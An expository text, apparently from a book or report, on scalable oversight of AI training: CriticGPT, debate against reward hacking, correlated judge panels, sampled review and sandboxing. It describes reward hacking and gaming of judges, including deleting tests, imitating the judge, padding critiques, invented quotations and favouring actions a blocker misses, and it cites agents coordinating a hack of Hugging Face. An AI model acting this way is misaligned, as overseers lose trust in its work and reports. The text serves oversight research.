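A developer can also give reviewers an AI assistant that points out possible faults. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI built one called CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and ranked critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model on those rankings and used it to train CriticGPT.

CriticGPT found more of the bugs inserted into code than contractors with a median of five years' Python experience. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But it also reported nonexistent bugs and flagged trivial points more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques found more problems than contractors working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent ones than CriticGPT alone.

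The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer found a fault serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. Part of this difference arises because the first group contained only answers that CriticGPT had criticized. CriticGPT still directed people to answers whose top ratings were wrong, and most of these answers were not code, even though CriticGPT had trained on code.

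McAleese and colleagues did not train a new policy on the improved labels. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but warned that a critic could introduce consistent biases, which might do more harm in training than the human mistakes it removes. Their tests used short pieces of code, without the many files and long command histories that a coding agent produces.

### Debate

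A reviewer may not know whether a critic's complaint is fair. In debate, one model defends a piece of work, another argues against it, and a judge decides between them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) tested debate in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a judging model provides the reward.

Researchers trained one model from Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash class both to solve competition-style mathematics problems, as the generator, and to write a short case against a solution, as the critic. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as the judge. It read the solution and the critique and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour and the critic's was the remainder, so a 6 to 2 vote for the generator gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge,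 which did not change during training, could solve 67% of the test problems on its own, and the generator soon did better than that.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| judge alone | 72.6% |
| judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between using the judge alone and using the correct answers. Probably more important, accuracy stayed near its peak with debate, whereas with the judge alone it fell while reward kept rising. A developer without an answer key doesn't know when accuracy has peaked, so they would stop at the right moment only by luck.

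Without a critic, the generator learned to write comments that imitated the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions after 30% of training. Over the same run, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the generator did not develop this behaviour, but it still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

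The critic could also exploit the judge. In early experiments without a length limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, and think that a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge without a restriction of this kind. The limit also prevents the critic from fully explaining a subtle error.

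Instructions had little lasting effect on the critic. It was usually prompted to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did, but because it was rewarded for winning, it eventually learned to object almost every time. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the generator reply restored accuracy almost to its level in debates with the ordinary judge.

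In the debate experiment, the critic saw only the written solution, and the judge decided only whether the answer was right. For a debate to catch the coding agent deleting a slow test alongside a good repair, the critic would need to see every command the agent ran, and the judge would have to treat the deletion as a reason to reject the work.

All the judges in that experiment were models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate made human judges more accurate, and helped most when they started out unsure. Weaker models did not improve comparably in most settings, and some became less accurate. If the human result holds for code review, a developer could reserve debates for rollouts that reviewers find difficult.

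### Panels of judging models

A panel of models is cheaper than a panel of people, but it may provide much less information than its size suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of statements. The models classified the second statement in each pair as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it.

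Kohli calculated how many independent judges would provide the same information:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9/4.13 = 2.18 effective votes. A tenth judge would add only 0.03, and at the same correlation, no number of judges could raise the total above 2.6.

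All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one item. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Its majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other sets of statements, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. Choosing models from different developers barely helped, and asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors slightly more correlated.

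Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous statements. But the panel also had only about two effective votes on RewardBench, a set of response comparisons with fixed correct answers. Kohli did not test long rollouts, where the correlation could be higher or lower.

Panels of ten people had 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. This comparison favours people, because the answer most people gave counted as correct, even if it was a shared misconception. The figures therefore cannot show whether people make the shared mistakes described earlier.

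The panel could still help choose which items people check. The judges disagreed on 681 items, which contained about 250 of the panel's 280 errors. If people reviewed only those items and judged them all correctly, they would remove about 90% of the errors by reading 68% of the material. They would not see the other 29 or so errors, where every judge chose the same wrong answer.

### What assistance changes

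Assistance can help because confirming a fault can be much easier than finding it. A reviewer might need 10 minutes to find a deleted test among hundreds of commands, but only one minute to check a command that a critic has quoted. At that speed, checking the 1,742 flags would take 29 hours instead of 290. The experiments with CriticGPT support this, since contractors often removed its suggested comments and ended up with fewer invented bugs. Debate may extend the approach to faults that are harder to confirm, by giving one model an incentive to challenge the other's claims.

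The objection to using an assistant is that people then check only what it reports. A false alarm takes a reviewer a minute, but a missed deletion goes directly into the reward, and training can then favour the kinds of deletion that the assistant misses. In that case, the assistant's errors have replaced the reviewer's. The Road Runner agent came to favour actions that its Blocker missed in the same way. Using several assistants may not prevent this, because they may all miss the same thing.

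Assistants can also be least reliable on the hardest problems, where people most need their help. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that had no answer key and rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of a problem set, compared with 0.6% in the easiest quarter. Reviewers who trusted this judge would penalize many of the model's correct answers to hard problems.

Which case applies depends on whether people can easily check the assistant's claims and whether the developer can measure what it misses. For deleted tests, people can read the command that deleted them, and the developer can plant deletions and count how many the assistant reports. Neither check is easy when the assistant claims that a design will fail in two years. The evidence is therefore better for using assistants to find faults than for letting them approve work unchecked.

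Human reviewers already rely heavily on AI tools. In a survey of 2,590 developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 82% had used AI to review code, and 80% of those used it for at least half of their reviews. Two reviewers who use the same assistant may make some of the same mistakes, so a developer who measures agreement between labellers should record which tools they used.

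### Harm that later correction can undo

How much checking is enough also depends on how much harm a single mistake can do. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, defines a low-stakes setting in his post *Low stakes alignment* as one where no small number of decisions matters much, so only a system's average behaviour is important. He proposes focusing on such settings to study how to find a good training objective separately from how to make a system reliable in every situation.

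In a low-stakes setting, a developer can correct mistakes after they happen. If the coding agent is given a new kind of project and starts deleting tests, reviewers find some of the deletions, label them and retrain the agent. This works if retraining is fast enough that little harm builds up in the meantime. The labels must also be right, because checking more samples does not correct a mistake that reviewers approve every time.

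Suppose reviewers read a random 3,000 of the 160,000 rollouts after the agent has finished, and always recognize a deletion. They have a 1.9% chance of reading any particular rollout, so on average the agent has made about 53 deletions by the time they first see one. This number doesn't depend on how rare deletions are. If deletions are ten times rarer, the first sighting takes ten times as many rollouts but still comes after about 53 deletions.

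That is acceptable when the agent works on copies of projects, because the developer can restore 53 tests and correct the rewards, but not when the agent can erase customers' records from a live database. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the AI evaluation organization METR, describes how OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Sampled review can help prevent actions like these from being repeated, but it comes too late to prevent the first occurrence.

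Checking every action in advance works only if the check is almost perfect. A screen that stops 90% of 160 harmful attempts still lets 16 through. To have a 95% chance of stopping all 160, it must miss fewer than about 1 attempt in 3,100. Confirming that miss rate takes about 9,400 planted attempts without a miss, by the 3/p rule, and the result covers only the kinds of attempt that the developer planted.

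Limiting what the agent can do is usually easier. The developer can run it on copies of projects, without network access or passwords to live systems, and require a person's approval for anything outside that environment. If 1 in 200 of the 160,000 rollouts needs approval, people have 800 requests to review, which takes about 67 hours at 5 minutes each. The agent has to wait for each answer, which is practical for 800 requests but not for every command in every rollout.
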